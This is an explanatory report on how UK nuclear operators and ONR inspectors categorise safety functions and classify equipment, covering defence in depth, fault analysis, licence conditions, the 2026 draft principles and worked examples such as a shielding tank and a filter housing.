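# Safety categorisation and classification in UK nuclear assessment, and its use as a model for assuring AI systems

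## What categorisation and classification are for, and the UK rules behind them

The operator of a British nuclear facility uses safety categorisation and classification to decide how much each part of the plant matters to safety, and so how well to build it and how much evidence to gather for it. Categorisation ranks safety functions, which are the specific things the plant must do to protect people from radiation. Classification ranks the equipment and human actions that deliver those functions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain, examines both when it judges whether a facility is safe.

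Two pieces of reactor equipment show why the ranking is needed. A trip system monitors measurements such as coolant pressure and temperature, and shuts down the chain reaction within seconds when one of them passes a limit. If it fails during a serious fault, the fuel can overheat and release radioactive material. A water-quality sensor reports impurities in the coolant that speed up corrosion. If the sensor drifts, the damage builds slowly, and a laboratory sample will usually expose the error long before a pipe weakens. If an operator held both items to a standard fit for the sensor, it would be relying on a shutdown system that nobody had properly proved. Holding both to the trip system's standard, with duplicate channels, nuclear-specific codes and independent assessment, would take effort away from the trip system or lead the operator to do without the sensor.

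ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), a guide for inspectors usually known as TAG 94, describes how safety functions determine engineering standards. The operator first states a function, such as stopping the chain reaction, and places it in Category A, B or C according to its significance. The operator then assigns each item that delivers the function to Class 1, 2 or 3, according to how much the function depends on it. The class reflects how confident the operator needs to be that the item will work, and it determines the standards for design, manufacture, installation, maintenance and testing. Human actions go through a similar process.

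ONR expects operators to rank functions separately from equipment, normally ranking the functions first, and not to let a preconceived design influence either ranking. This matters because an engineer who has already chosen a cheap instrument has a motive to judge its function minor.

### The safety case and its layers of defence

The rankings form part of a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. The case links claims, such as "the reactor will shut down after this fault", through arguments to evidence such as calculations and test results. Its main user is the operator, whose managers, designers and plant staff need to know which controls keep the facility safe. ONR cautions that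 producing a safety case does not make an installation safe unless the operator also carries out what the case requires.

Nuclear designers use defence in depth, a series of barriers that are as independent of one another as possible, so that if one fails, the next can compensate. A safety case therefore rarely relies on a single piece of equipment. ONR recognises five levels of defence, following the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that issues nuclear safety standards.

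| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, sound construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control systems, alarms, operating procedures |
| 3 | Control the faults that the design allows for | Protective equipment, multiple barriers, fault procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those faults | Further equipment and procedures for managing accidents |
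| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response on and off the site |

Functions at the first two levels mostly belong to safety-related systems, and those at the higher levels to safety systems. In ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026), which accompanies the draft principles, a safety system acts in response to a fault and has no operational job. The trip system is one example. A safety-related system does an operational job that also benefits safety, as the controls that hold a reactor at steady power do. The two labels describe a system's purpose and do not determine its class.

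Ranking suits the fifth level less well. Evacuation, sheltering and iodine tablets depend on emergency responders and are often not fully under the operator's control. ONR still expects these measures to be in place and ready for use, but its inspectors may decide that a rigorous scheme of categories and classes is not the best way to ensure this.

### Two ways of analysing faults

To know how significant a function is, the operator has to know what would happen without it and how often it would be needed. The operator uses two kinds of analysis to work this out.

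Design basis analysis is deliberately pessimistic. It covers the faults that a facility ought to withstand. In ONR's draft, these are broadly the faults that are likely to occur more often than about once in 100,000 years and could cause more than a threshold dose if no safety measure worked. For a person off the site, the threshold is 1 millisievert (mSv) for faults more frequent than once in 1,000 years, 10 mSv for those between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 mSv for rarer faults. By comparison, the official code of practice on radiation at work expects employers to make it unlikely that staff who do not work with radiation will receive more than 1 mSv in a year.

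For each such fault, the analyst assumes the worst single failure anywhere in the safety measures that the case relies on, the worst combination of equipment that the rules allow to be out for maintenance, and the worst starting conditions they allow. The analyst takes no credit for ordinary equipment that might have helped. If the remaining measures still bring the facility to a stable, safe state, the design tolerates the fault.

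Probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) is meant to be realistic. It combines the frequency of initiating faults with the chances of equipment failure, human error and common cause failure (one shared cause that disables several items at once) to estimate how often each kind of accident would occur. It is particularly useful for showing where risk is concentrated. In the draft, ONR asks operators to identify and justify any type of accident, or feature of the facility, that contributes a disproportionate share of the total risk, around a tenth or more. ONR expects a PSA for power reactors and complex designs, but not for every store or laboratory. For the highest hazards it also expects a third exercise, severe accident analysis, to work out what could be done if the other two proved wrong or incomplete.

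ONR wants classification to rest primarily on deterministic methods, mainly design basis analysis, with PSA and engineering judgement as a complement. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, which sets common reference levels for its members, takes the same position. This makes sense because a PSA needs a failure probability for each system, and that number is credible only if someone has built and maintained the system to a suitable standard. The class determines that standard, so an operator who derived the class from the PSA alone would be relying on failure probabilities that already assume a class.

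### What binds the operator and what guides the inspector

The legal requirements come mainly from two Acts of Parliament. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from installing or operating a nuclear installation of a defined type without a licence from ONR, and allows ONR to attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer in Great Britain to protect employees and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable".

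Regulators usually express this second duty as reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR applies the same test under either phrase, although legal proceedings should use the words of the Act. Operators start from recognised good practice in engineering and operation. Where good practice is unclear or does not fully apply, the operator must keep adding measures until it can show that the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, as ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) explains. The operator must therefore take a measure even if it costs somewhat more than its benefit. Classification helps by identifying which good practice applies to which item.

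None of the licence conditions lays down a set of categories or classes. They require things that an operator could hardly do well without one, and ONR connects them to classification as follows:

- Licence condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. ONR expects those arrangements to set out the operator's method for categorising functions and classifying equipment.
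- Licence condition 23 requires an adequate safety case, which also identifies the limits and conditions that safe operation depends on. ONR expects the case to contain the categories and classes themselves, and expects the operator to use them in designing and running the plant.
- Licence condition 28 requires regular and systematic examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of all plant that may affect safety. The class shows how much confidence in an item this work has to preserve over the years.

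Conditions 17 and 27 are also relevant. Condition 17 concerns management systems. Condition 27 forbids an operator from running a facility unless suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms, devices and circuits are connected and in good working order.

ONR writes the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), and the Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs) that expand on them, to help its own inspectors make consistent judgements. Most of the principles use the word "should". ONR keeps "must" for a short list of fundamental principles that closely reflect the law and international obligations. Inspectors choose the principles that suit the facility and look for an overall balance of safety rather than checking off every principle.

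So an operator does not break the law just by departing from the SAPs on classification. An inspector who thinks a pump's class is too low has to connect the objection to a legal duty, for instance by arguing that the safety case is inadequate or that the operator has not made a reasonably practicable improvement. ONR does not impose a scheme either. In 2014 it said that several were in use in the UK and "recommended" one with three classes. In the 2026 draft it states that there is "no prescribed scheme" and assumes three categories and three classes only for the purposes of the text.

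An operator with an unusual method still has to satisfy ONR that it achieves outcomes equivalent to those of the principles, and ONR warned in 2014 that it might need to examine such a demonstration in greater depth. ONR also advises early discussion of any substantial departure. Most operators will find it easier to use a scheme close to the one in the guidance, so the principles and guidance have considerable practical influence even though they have no legal force.

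### How the guidance developed

The idea of ranking reactor equipment by its safety function is several decades old. The IAEA published a guide on safety functions and component classification in 1979, withdrew it in 2000, and issued its successor, SSG-30, in 2014. British regulators published editions of their own principles in 1979, 1983, 1988 and 1992, followed by a fuller revision in 2006.

After the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the Chief Nuclear Inspector reported in 2011 that the 2006 SAPs had no significant gaps, but recommended a review to make sure they reflected the lessons of the accident. ONR published a new edition in 2014 and kept the 2006 numbering for continuity. Detailed guidance on categorisation and classification followed in November 2015. In January 2020, ONR corrected minor errors in the 2014 edition and updated its references to legislation.

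The current version of TAG 94, issue 2.1, dates from May 2025. ONR removed prescriptive language and guidance specific to single engineering disciplines from it, and added explicit references to the Western European reference levels. Inspectors use it to assess proposed reactor designs, new construction, modifications to existing plant and the periodic safety reviews that every licensed site must carry out.

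### The 2026 revision

By September 2025, ONR (2025) had begun a full review of the SAPs, with publication planned for summer 2026. That timetable slipped, and according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, with the final edition due in December. The draft's wording and numbers can still change until ONR publishes the final edition.

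ONR's consultation document (2026) describes a much shorter text, drafted with the help of AI under human oversight. The text puts more emphasis on the graded approach, in which the depth of a safety demonstration rises with the risk. ONR leaves open a further revision after 2026, and it intends to update its risk framework once a government expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk has reported.

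In the draft, ONR changes the first step of the chain, where operators identify their faults. ONR tells inspectors checking this step not to treat a fault as significant if the possible dose falls below a "regulatory focus level", which for faults is 0.1 mSv off the site and 0.5 mSv on it. The corresponding figures in the 2014 edition, then called basic safety objectives, were 0.01 and 0.1 mSv. The higher levels should leave operators with fewer small faults to analyse, and so with fewer minor functions to rank.

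The draft also drops the numbering used since 2006, which can confuse readers because "ECS.2" now has two meanings. In the 2014 edition and in TAG 94, it is the principle on classifying equipment. In the draft, it is the principle on categorising functions, and classification has moved to ECS.4. Existing safety cases and guides that cite the old numbers will stay in use for years. The draft's principle on classification also covers "safety measures", which include design features and human actions as well as equipment. The 2014 principle named only structures, systems and components, and the text beneath it dealt with human actions.

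| Subject | 2014 edition | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | EKP.3 | KP.4 |
| Identifying safety functions | EKP.4 | ECS.1 |
| Categorising safety functions | ECS.1 | ECS.2 |
| Identifying safety measures | EKP.5 | ECS.3 |
| Classifying equipment and other safety measures | ECS.2 | ECS.4 |
| Codes and standards | ECS.3 | ECS.7 |
| What to do where no code or standard exists | ECS.4 and ECS.5 | Text under ECS.7 |
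| Qualification, the demonstration that an item will work in the conditions it will meet | EQU.1 | ECS.9 |

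## Identifying the safety functions

If an operator leaves a safety function off its list, the function gets no category, and the equipment that performs it may get no particular attention. ONR therefore expects operators to draw up the list by structured analysis. Operators may choose their own method, but ONR's example divides a few broad purposes into more specific ones.

### The fundamental functions

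For a reactor, the broad purposes are the three fundamental safety functions:

- Control of reactivity means keeping the chain reaction at the intended level, stopping it when necessary and preventing it from starting again.
- Removal of heat has to continue after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive products in the fuel go on decaying and giving off heat. Without cooling, the fuel can melt.
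- Confinement of radioactive material means keeping it behind barriers such as the metal cladding around the fuel and the containment building.

These purposes stay the same in an accident, but the plant may have lost control of one or more of them. The task is then to restore that control.

Other facilities need a similar list that fits their own hazards. Confinement always applies. Control of reactivity applies wherever a process handles fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Control of temperature applies wherever radioactive material or a chemical reaction generates heat. In some cases ONR also accepts a fourth function, control of direct exposure to radiation, because a source can harm someone nearby even if no material escapes.

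Designers differ on which safety function should cover this last hazard. Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Objectives and Design Rules for SSCs* (2025), part of the safety case for a small pressurised water reactor, makes control of radiation exposure a fourth fundamental function. The IAEA's 2014 guide SSG-30, *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, puts shielding under the third function, alongside confinement. Either arrangement works as long as shielding is included.

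### From broad purposes to specific functions

An instruction to "remove heat" does not tell a designer what to build. The analyst therefore takes a particular situation and asks what has to happen in it for the broad purpose to succeed. ONR gives examples from three kinds of plant:

| Broad purpose | Situation | More specific functions |
|---|---|---|
| Control of temperature | Normal operation of a spent fuel pond | Monitor temperature and water level, detect leaks, circulate the coolant, control the transfer of heat to a heat sink |
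| Control of reactivity | Recovery from a specific fault in a chemical processing plant | Detect the unsafe condition, store and inject a substance that absorbs neutrons |
| Confinement | The aftermath of a reactor accident | Prevent an explosive atmosphere from forming, because a detonation could damage the containment building |

A power reactor needs a much longer list. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the reactor design that EDF chose for Hinkley Point C, divides the three fundamental functions into more specific "plant level" functions, because the companies judged the original three too broad to lead to physical solutions. Heat removal, for instance, became four functions: keep enough water in the reactor coolant system, carry heat from the core to the coolant, carry it from the coolant to the ultimate heat sink, and cool the fuel stored elsewhere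 on the site.

The companies settled on 16 plant-level functions, two of which fitted none of the three headings. One is to prevent or limit component failures that would impair another function. The other is to maintain conditions in which safety systems can operate and staff can work.

AREVA NP and EDF then combined each plant-level function with an operating condition and a level of defence in depth to define narrower functions. Under fault conditions, "shut down the reactor and keep it shut down" gives the function of inserting negative reactivity quickly to slow the chain reaction. Carrying heat to the ultimate heat sink gives the function of feeding water to the steam generators. Categories apply to these narrower functions, so one broad function can have different categories in different conditions.

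The IAEA recommends identifying functions separately for each state of the plant. At full power, the steam generators carry heat away from a pressurised water reactor. When the reactor is open for refuelling, other equipment has to remove the heat, and an analyst who considered only full power would miss that function. ONR expects the analysis to cover standby, shutdown and maintenance as well as production. It should also cover construction, commissioning, clean-out after operations end, decommissioning, faults and hazards in combination, and managing a release that has already happened.

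Some functions are easy to overlook because they do not act on the reactor directly. The IAEA includes supporting functions with the primary function that depends on them. It also asks designers to consider the monitoring that plant staff and off-site emergency responders would rely on in an accident.

### Connecting the list to the faults

Dividing up broad purposes does not by itself show which faults threaten them. ONR expects the list to reflect normal operation and every significant fault sequence, including sequences that start with a hazard such as a fire or flood. Rolls-Royce SMR makes the connection in five main steps:

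1. Engineers hold workshops to work out how the normal operating systems might fail and what might undermine the safety measures.
2. They record the hazards in a log and screen out any that the design has eliminated or that do not apply.
3. They group the remaining hazards into initiating events, estimate how often each would occur, and check the list against known faults in pressurised water reactors.
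4. They enter each event in a fault schedule, which sets out the functions needed to prevent, control or mitigate it and the safety measures that deliver them.
5. They turn the functions into requirements on particular equipment, including support systems such as emergency power and ventilation.

The process is iterative, because a designer cannot analyse faults in detail until there is a design, and the analysis then changes the design. ONR therefore accepts preliminary classes during development, as long as the fault analysis eventually confirms or corrects them.

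Working downwards can still leave gaps, so AREVA NP and EDF added a check in the opposite direction. They required every component and structure to be linked to at least one function, whether or not that function concerned safety. If a component has no link, either a function is missing or nobody has explained what the component is for.

### Why the wording should leave out the equipment

ONR expects operators to describe a safety function with minimal reference to the physical means of achieving it, whether they are designing new plant or modifying existing plant. For example, "relieve excess pressure in the vessel" is a function, while "open the relief valve" is one way of achieving it.

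The second wording can cause mistakes in design, testing and ranking. A designer who reads it has no reason to consider a bursting disc, a thin plate that gives way at a set pressure. An engineer could test that the valve opens without checking whether it releases enough steam. An analyst might rank the function lower because the vessel has two valves, although a rupture would do the same harm however many valves there were. ONR expects the ranking to ignore such duplication, which is much easier if the wording does not mention the valves.

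A preconceived design can also distort the list as a whole. If an analyst compiles the list by writing down what each item of equipment does, every function on it will have an item to deliver it. The design will appear complete even if it lacks something essential, because the analyst never asked what the plant needed.

In SSG-30, the IAEA acknowledged that its earlier guides on classification had not described how to derive the important equipment from the fundamental safety objective. Most schemes had therefore relied on experience and analysis of specific designs, which works reasonably well for another reactor of the same type but helps much less with a new kind of facility or technology.

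In newer fields, a safety function is easily confused with the means of performing it. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), which deals with robots, defines a safety function as "a mechanism for implementing mitigation strategies", although it also treats equipment as the means of performing functions. For a robot working beside a vessel of radioactive liquid, the function would be to avoid breaching the vessel. Collision-avoidance software is one way to do this, but a fixed barrier, or a robot too light to do any damage, might also prevent a breach and require far less proof.

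In practice, the separation of functions from physical means is a matter of degree. AREVA NP and EDF state that their plant-level functions do not refer to physical means, yet three of the six confinement functions name the fuel cladding, the boundary of the coolant system and the reactor containment. This probably does little harm, since no designer of a pressurised water reactor would leave those barriers out, but naming equipment matters more when the designer could still choose something different.

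The IAEA recommends classifying what it calls design provisions directly by the consequences of their failure, without first categorising a function. These provisions include the shell of a reactor pressure vessel and the concrete walls that shield workers. AREVA NP and EDF instead defined a function for the vessel, which was to prevent its rupture. The two approaches are much alike here, because both require the analyst to ask what would happen if the vessel broke.

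### How far to break the functions down

ONR expects the breakdown of safety functions to continue at least until the roles of the different safety systems and safety-related systems are clear in every operating state, including accidents. The operator should categorise functions at that level or a more detailed one, then classify equipment at the same level. Functions and equipment will not always match one to one, since one pump may serve several functions and a function may need several systems.

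If the analyst stops breaking functions down too early, one broad function may cover both vital and minor tasks. Giving the whole function the category of its most important task puts trivial parts in the top class. If the analyst notices only the minor task, the vital one gets too low a category.

However, breaking functions down further adds work, because each additional function needs its own category, justification and link to the fault analysis. Dividing a system between classes also creates boundaries, and ONR expects the design to stop a failure in a lower-class part from spreading to a higher-class one. By default, all parts of a system inherit its class. An operator who wants a lower class for some parts has to refine the functions or, in a simple case, explain the role of those parts in delivering the function.

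ONR illustrates the choice with a tank of water that shields sealed radiography sources, which are radioactive sources used to take images through solid objects. The sources give off no significant heat, so the water is there for shielding and not for cooling. A treatment system draws off some of the water, pumps it through a filter and returns it to the tank. At first sight, this is a minor cleaning system, but it has two functions with very different consequences:

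| Function | If it fails | Likely category | Parts that deliver it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and maintain the water quality | The sources corrode to a limited extent over time, and an operator who inhales or swallows some contaminated water may receive a small dose | C | Pump impeller, filter element, sensors, control system | 3 |
| Keep the treatment system watertight | The shielding water escapes, and an operator may quickly receive a fatal dose | A | Flanges, pipework, seals where the sensors enter, pump body | 1 |

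Each group of parts is the main means of delivering its function, so its class follows directly from the function's category.

Without the breakdown, the operator would have to build the whole system to Class 1, including a filter element whose failure would only let the water get dirty. ONR uses the example to warn against such over-classification. Under-classification would be more dangerous. An analyst who wrote only "keep the water clean" would assign the whole system to Category C, and the operator might then connect a tank of lethal sources to Class 3 pipework.

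The pump body is in Class 1 because it holds the water in, while the impeller, which only moves the water, is in Class 3. Classifying them separately works only if their functions are independent. If a broken impeller could crack the pump body, a Class 3 part could defeat a Class 1 function. ONR's principles allow different codes and standards for different parts of one item if the operator can show that the parts deliver their functions independently. Otherwise, the whole item has to meet the standards for its most important function. For a small pump, an operator might find it cheaper to build the whole pump to the higher standard than to prove independence.

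The example also shows how the wording of a safety function can fix a design too early. The second function refers to the treatment system, so it is based on a design in which a leak there could drain the tank. If the analyst had written "keep enough water above the sources", a designer might have placed both pipe connections near the surface, so that a broken pipe could drain only the top layer. Much of the pipework might then not have needed to be Class 1.

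### Signs of a poor breakdown

An inspector can find many weaknesses in a list of functions before looking at any of the categories:

- Some entries describe equipment. A simple test is to ask whether a different device could satisfy the wording. If not, the analyst has probably written down a design decision.
- Operating states are missing. A list based only on production will leave out maintenance and decommissioning, when workers may have to open barriers that normally protect them. In its 2026 draft, ONR expects a complete safety case to consider all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards.
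- A single entry covers both preventing a fault and responding to it. ONR prefers distinct functions for these roles wherever possible, partly because a combined entry makes it easier to group several systems under one class and hide a weak one among them.
- Every part of a large system has the same class. This may be a deliberate choice to avoid further analysis, but it may also mean that nobody looked for separate functions within the system.
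- Support is missing. A cooling function may depend on electricity, lubrication and ventilation that appear nowhere in the analysis.
- The list has no trace back to the fault analysis. In the draft, ONR expects the requirements that come from each function to be traceable back to the hazard and fault analysis and forward to the evidence that the design works. An inspector can test this by choosing a function and asking which faults call on it, then choosing a fault and asking which functions deal with it. If the first question has no answer, the operator has no sound basis for the function's category. If the second has none, the plant may have no protection against that fault.

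## Ranking each function by consequence and frequency of demand

Once the operator has a list of safety functions, it gives each one a category. ONR wrote its 2014 principles on the assumption that there are three:

- Category A functions play a principal role in ensuring nuclear safety.
- Category B functions make a significant contribution to nuclear safety.
- Category C functions contribute to nuclear safety in any other way.

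Two engineers could accept these definitions and still disagree about a function's category, because distinguishing a principal role from a significant contribution takes judgement. ONR therefore expects the operator's scheme to be specific enough for different people to reach the same category, with some flexibility for unforeseen circumstances. The scheme should also state the sources of its inputs, such as the PSA for fault frequencies.

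In the 2014 principles, ONR lists three factors that a scheme should take into account:

1. The consequence of failing to deliver the function.
2. The likelihood that the plant will call on the function.
3. The extent to which the plant needs the function, directly or indirectly, to prevent faults, protect against them or mitigate their consequences.

The word "indirectly" covers functions such as supplying electricity to an emergency cooling pump. Losing the supply harms nobody until the plant needs the pump. In the 2026 draft, ONR still expects a scheme to use consequence and likelihood, but makes the third factor optional and describes it differently. A scheme "may" consider how important the function is in ending a fault sequence and how it compares with related functions at other levels of defence in depth.

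### Why backup equipment does not lower the category

ONR expects a function to keep the same category regardless of how many systems can deliver it or what kind they are. For example, relieving pressure in a vessel would keep the same category whether the vessel had one relief valve or two.

Letting backup equipment lower a function's category would be circular, because the category determines how well the operator has to build that equipment. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. An analyst might use that figure to justify a lower category, which would allow the operator to buy cheaper pumps. If the cheaper pumps each failed once in 10 demands, both would fail together once in 100, and the lower category would no longer be justified.

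A common cause failure, such as a flood in the room where both pumps stand, could also disable both. Backup equipment does matter when the operator assigns classes, because the function's category is already settled by then.

### The dose if the function fails

The analyst first needs the unmitigated consequence, the radiation dose that someone could receive if the plant did not deliver the function and no other protection worked. The analyst needs one dose for a person on the licensed site and another for a person outside it.

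The assumption that nothing else works has one exception. Under ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), another guide for inspectors, the analyst may take credit for a passive feature, such as a thick concrete shield wall, if the fault would not affect it. The safety case must then identify the wall and show that it will work. When ranking the wall's own shielding function, however, the analyst must assume the wall is missing.

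The dose also depends on how people behave. ONR generally expects the analyst to assume that the exposed person stays at the point of greatest dose for the maximum duration, in the conditions that produce the highest dose. The analysis can include emergency countermeasures only if they are highly likely to happen.

The "maximum" duration is a cautious upper bound, not the worst case imaginable. If workers would clearly notice the fault and could still leave, the analyst may assume they do so within a reasonable time. That time should allow for delays such as a blocked exit, an injury, initial confusion or an attempt to fix the problem. If nothing reveals the fault, a worker might remain exposed for a whole shift, and a member of the public for a day or more.

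For design basis faults, the operator should already have conservative doses from the fault analysis and can reuse them. For other functions, ONR accepts a best estimate. This saves work, but the two sets of doses are not strictly comparable. A function just outside the design basis may seem less important than one just inside it partly because the analyst made less pessimistic assumptions about it.

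### How often the plant needs the function

The second number is the total frequency of demand. ONR usually treats a function of normal operation, such as keeping contaminated air inside a duct, as being in continuous demand. The plant relies on it all the time, so a failure matters immediately. The function's category therefore depends almost entirely on the dose.

For a function that responds to faults, the analyst adds the best-estimate frequencies of all the fault sequences that require it. If ten kinds of fault each occur once in 5,000 years and all require emergency cooling, the plant needs emergency cooling once in 500 years. In its principles for design basis analysis, ONR warns operators not to subdivide similar faults to evade requirements. Using the total frequency removes most of the advantage of subdividing them.

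Some sequences include the failure of an earlier system. ONR gives the example of an electric furnace that heats radioactive material. A trip system cuts off the power if the furnace overheats, and if that fails, bursting discs relieve the pressure. If the furnace overheated once in 10 years and the trip system failed once in 1,000 demands, the plant would need the discs once in 10,000 years. Pressure relief could then have a lower category than cutting off the power, if the operator defines it as a separate function.

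This comes close to giving credit for other equipment. It is reasonable only if the first function keeps its high category, so that the trip system is as reliable as the calculation assumes, and if no single cause could disable both the trip system and the discs.

### Placing the function on the charts

The analyst then places the function on two charts, one for doses off the site and one for doses on it. The vertical axis shows the total frequency of demand and the horizontal axis shows the unmitigated dose. Each chart has a region for each category. ONR marks these values on the axes:

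| Axis | Values marked |
|---|---|
| Frequency of demand, both charts | Once in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years |
| Dose off the site | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 mSv |
| Dose on the site | 0.1, 2, 20, 200 and 500 mSv |

Most of the doses come from Target 4 in the 2014 principles, which deals with design basis faults. Target 4 has an upper level, the basic safety level, which rises as faults become rarer. It also has a lower level, the basic safety objective, below which inspectors need not seek further improvements. The operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues below both levels. ONR sets them as follows:

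| Frequency of the initiating fault | On site | Off site |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety level: more than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Basic safety level: once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Basic safety level: once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |
| Basic safety objective: all frequencies | 0.1 mSv | 0.01 mSv |

For the most frequent faults, the basic safety levels equal the legal limits on annual exposure in normal operation, though they are not legal limits for faults. They are 20 mSv for employees who work with radiation and 1 mSv for the public. The off-site level rises tenfold with each tenfold fall in the frequency band, but the last on-site increase is much smaller, from 200 to 500 mSv.

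ONR uses Target 4 twice. First, its basic safety levels set the unmitigated dose above which a fault goes into design basis analysis. Later, an inspector takes the dose that remains when the safety measures work and compares it with both of the target's levels, to help judge whether the measures are good enough. Categorisation uses only the unmitigated dose.

Although the frequencies in Target 4 and on the charts look the same, Target 4 uses the frequency of one initiating fault, while the charts use the total frequency of demand on a function. In the emergency cooling example, each fault falls in Target 4's middle band, but the function belongs in the most frequent part of the chart.

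ONR draws the boundaries between the categories as lines on the charts and describes the regions as indicative. Its written guidance and worked examples fix a few points:

- If a fault's unmitigated dose exceeds the basic safety level, the functions that deal with it will normally be in Category A or B.
- In an example about a filter housing, the on-site boundary between Categories B and C is at 2 mSv.
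- In the same example, an on-site dose of 100 mSv still gives an initial Category B.
- In the furnace example, a function whose failure could kill the operator is in Category A.

ONR does not state a frequency for the filter example, but the demand is presumably continuous because containing radioactive material is part of normal operation. If so, Category A begins somewhere above 100 mSv on the on-site chart, even for the most frequent demands. That threshold is at least five times the basic safety level for frequent faults.

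ONR settled on the regions through long discussions inside and outside the organisation, not by a formula, and they reflect an average of the regions that many operators were using. The 2019 edition of the guide had charts with the same axis values. The charts are therefore good evidence of what the British industry has found workable, but they do not prove that the boundaries are in the right place. ONR expects an operator who adopts this approach to choose regions that suit its own site. Inspectors then ask whether the resulting design meets good practice and whether doing more would be grossly disproportionate.

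When the two charts give different categories, the higher one applies. Suppose a filter in a tall chimney has to work continuously, and its failure would give 1 mSv to a worker on the site and 2 mSv to someone living downwind. The on-site dose is below the 2 mSv boundary, which suggests Category C. But the off-site dose is above the 1 mSv basic safety level, which would normally put the function in Category A or B, so the operator cannot use the low on-site dose to justify Category C.

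### Adjusting the first result

The charts consider only the dose to the most exposed person and the frequency of demand. In a second step, the analyst considers matters that those two numbers leave out. ONR gives no detailed rules for this step. It lists six factors that should prompt an inspector to look more closely at the operator's method:

- **Insights from PSA and severe accident analysis.** These may raise the category. A PSA might show, for instance, that a support function of apparently minor importance contributes to many different accidents.
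- **Longer-term risk from recovery and clean-up.** This may also raise the category. A leak into a sealed cell might give nobody an immediate dose, yet leave workers with years of hazardous decontamination.
- **The nature of the doses on the site.** The analyst considers how many people the failure would affect, whether they are radiation workers, other staff or visitors, and how quickly the harm would occur. The category may go up or down.
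- **The function's place in defence in depth.** An operator may lower the category of a preventive function if it raises the category of a protective function to compensate. This can help where an operator cannot practicably build a complex control system to the highest standard. A function that extends over several levels of defence may need a higher category.
- **The effect of partial delivery.** Half the normal cooling flow may prevent most of the harm. In other cases, partial delivery is worse than none. If a ventilation system stops extracting air from a contaminated room but keeps supplying it, the rising pressure can push contamination into the corridor.
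- **The function's role in reaching a stable, safe state.** In this state, the chain reaction has stopped, heat removal is adequate and any continuing release is limited. Some operators give a high category to the functions that first bring the plant under control, and a lower one to those that later take it from there to a stable, safe state.

This flexibility is useful, but it also lets an operator argue for the category it wanted from the start. The clearest case is when an operator lowers the category of a preventive function and relies more on a protective one. The overall level of safety stays the same only if the operator also raises the category of the protective function, so an inspector needs to examine the two changes together.

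### The filter housing

ONR illustrates the second step with an air filter in an airtight housing, which is part of the ventilation system of a laboratory that handles radioactive material. Radioactivity gradually builds up in the filter. The safety function is to contain it, and the example considers what would happen if the housing suddenly failed in three different situations:

| Situation | Dose | People exposed | Initial category | Category after refinement |
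|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing inside the laboratory | 3 mSv | 1 trained radiation worker | B | Arguably C |
| Housing outside, near a canteen | 2 mSv | 100 people, many of them not radiation workers | B | B |
| A much larger release on the site | 100 mSv | 1,000 people | B | A |

In the first situation, the radioactive material falls on a worker below, who inhales some of it. Nobody outside the laboratory receives a dose, because the room acts as a second barrier. The worker's 3 mSv dose puts the function in Category B, which would typically put the filter housing in Class 2.

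Several circumstances favour a lower category. The laboratory has airborne radioactivity monitors and evacuation arrangements. The worker is trained and monitored, and wears a simple dust mask because of other hazards in the room. The calculated dose is close to the 2 mSv boundary even with many pessimistic assumptions. ONR concludes that Category B might be grossly disproportionate, and that the operator could argue for Category C and a Class 3 housing.

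This argument gives some credit to other protective measures, which is hard to reconcile with ranking a function as if nothing else worked. ONR answers that the monitors and masks do not make containment less significant, but they do reduce the risk from a fault whose consequences are already fairly low. In the 2014 principles, ONR wrote that categorisation should take "no account" of redundancy, diversity or independence in the design. The current guide softens this to "not usually", and the 2026 draft to "generally". An operator who relies on the argument should also expect to keep the monitors, evacuation arrangements and masks. If the laboratory stopped requiring masks because the other hazards had gone, the case for Category C would be weaker.

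In the second situation, each person receives a smaller dose than the laboratory worker, but the function stays in Category B. The release reaches 100 people in a canteen, including catering and administrative staff, with no significant measures in place to reduce their exposure. The on-site chart applies equally to them and to trained radiation workers, because it is based on people's location rather than their job. ONR does distinguish between jobs for normal operation, where the basic safety level for a year's exposure is 20 mSv for employees who work with radiation and 2 mSv for other employees on the site. The second step lets the analyst account for this difference.

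The third situation shows the main weakness of the charts. The total dose to everyone exposed is 3 person-millisieverts in the laboratory, 200 in the canteen and 100,000 in the large release. The initial category is B every time, despite the more than 30,000-fold increase, because the charts use the dose to one person. ONR considers it reasonable to raise the function to Category A for the large release and to seek a Class 1 housing. It adds that other principles and good practice would count strongly against any design in which the failure of a single barrier could expose so many people. A Class 1 housing would make that failure less likely, but the site would still depend on one barrier.

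### Results close to a boundary

A small change in an assumption can move a function into a different category. Suppose a worker's dose builds up steadily, reaching 2 mSv after four minutes and 3 mSv after six. An analyst who assumed the worker escaped in three and a half minutes could place the function in Category C instead of B, even though the plant was unchanged. The main equipment would then typically fall from Class 2 to Class 3, with a lower expectation of reliability.

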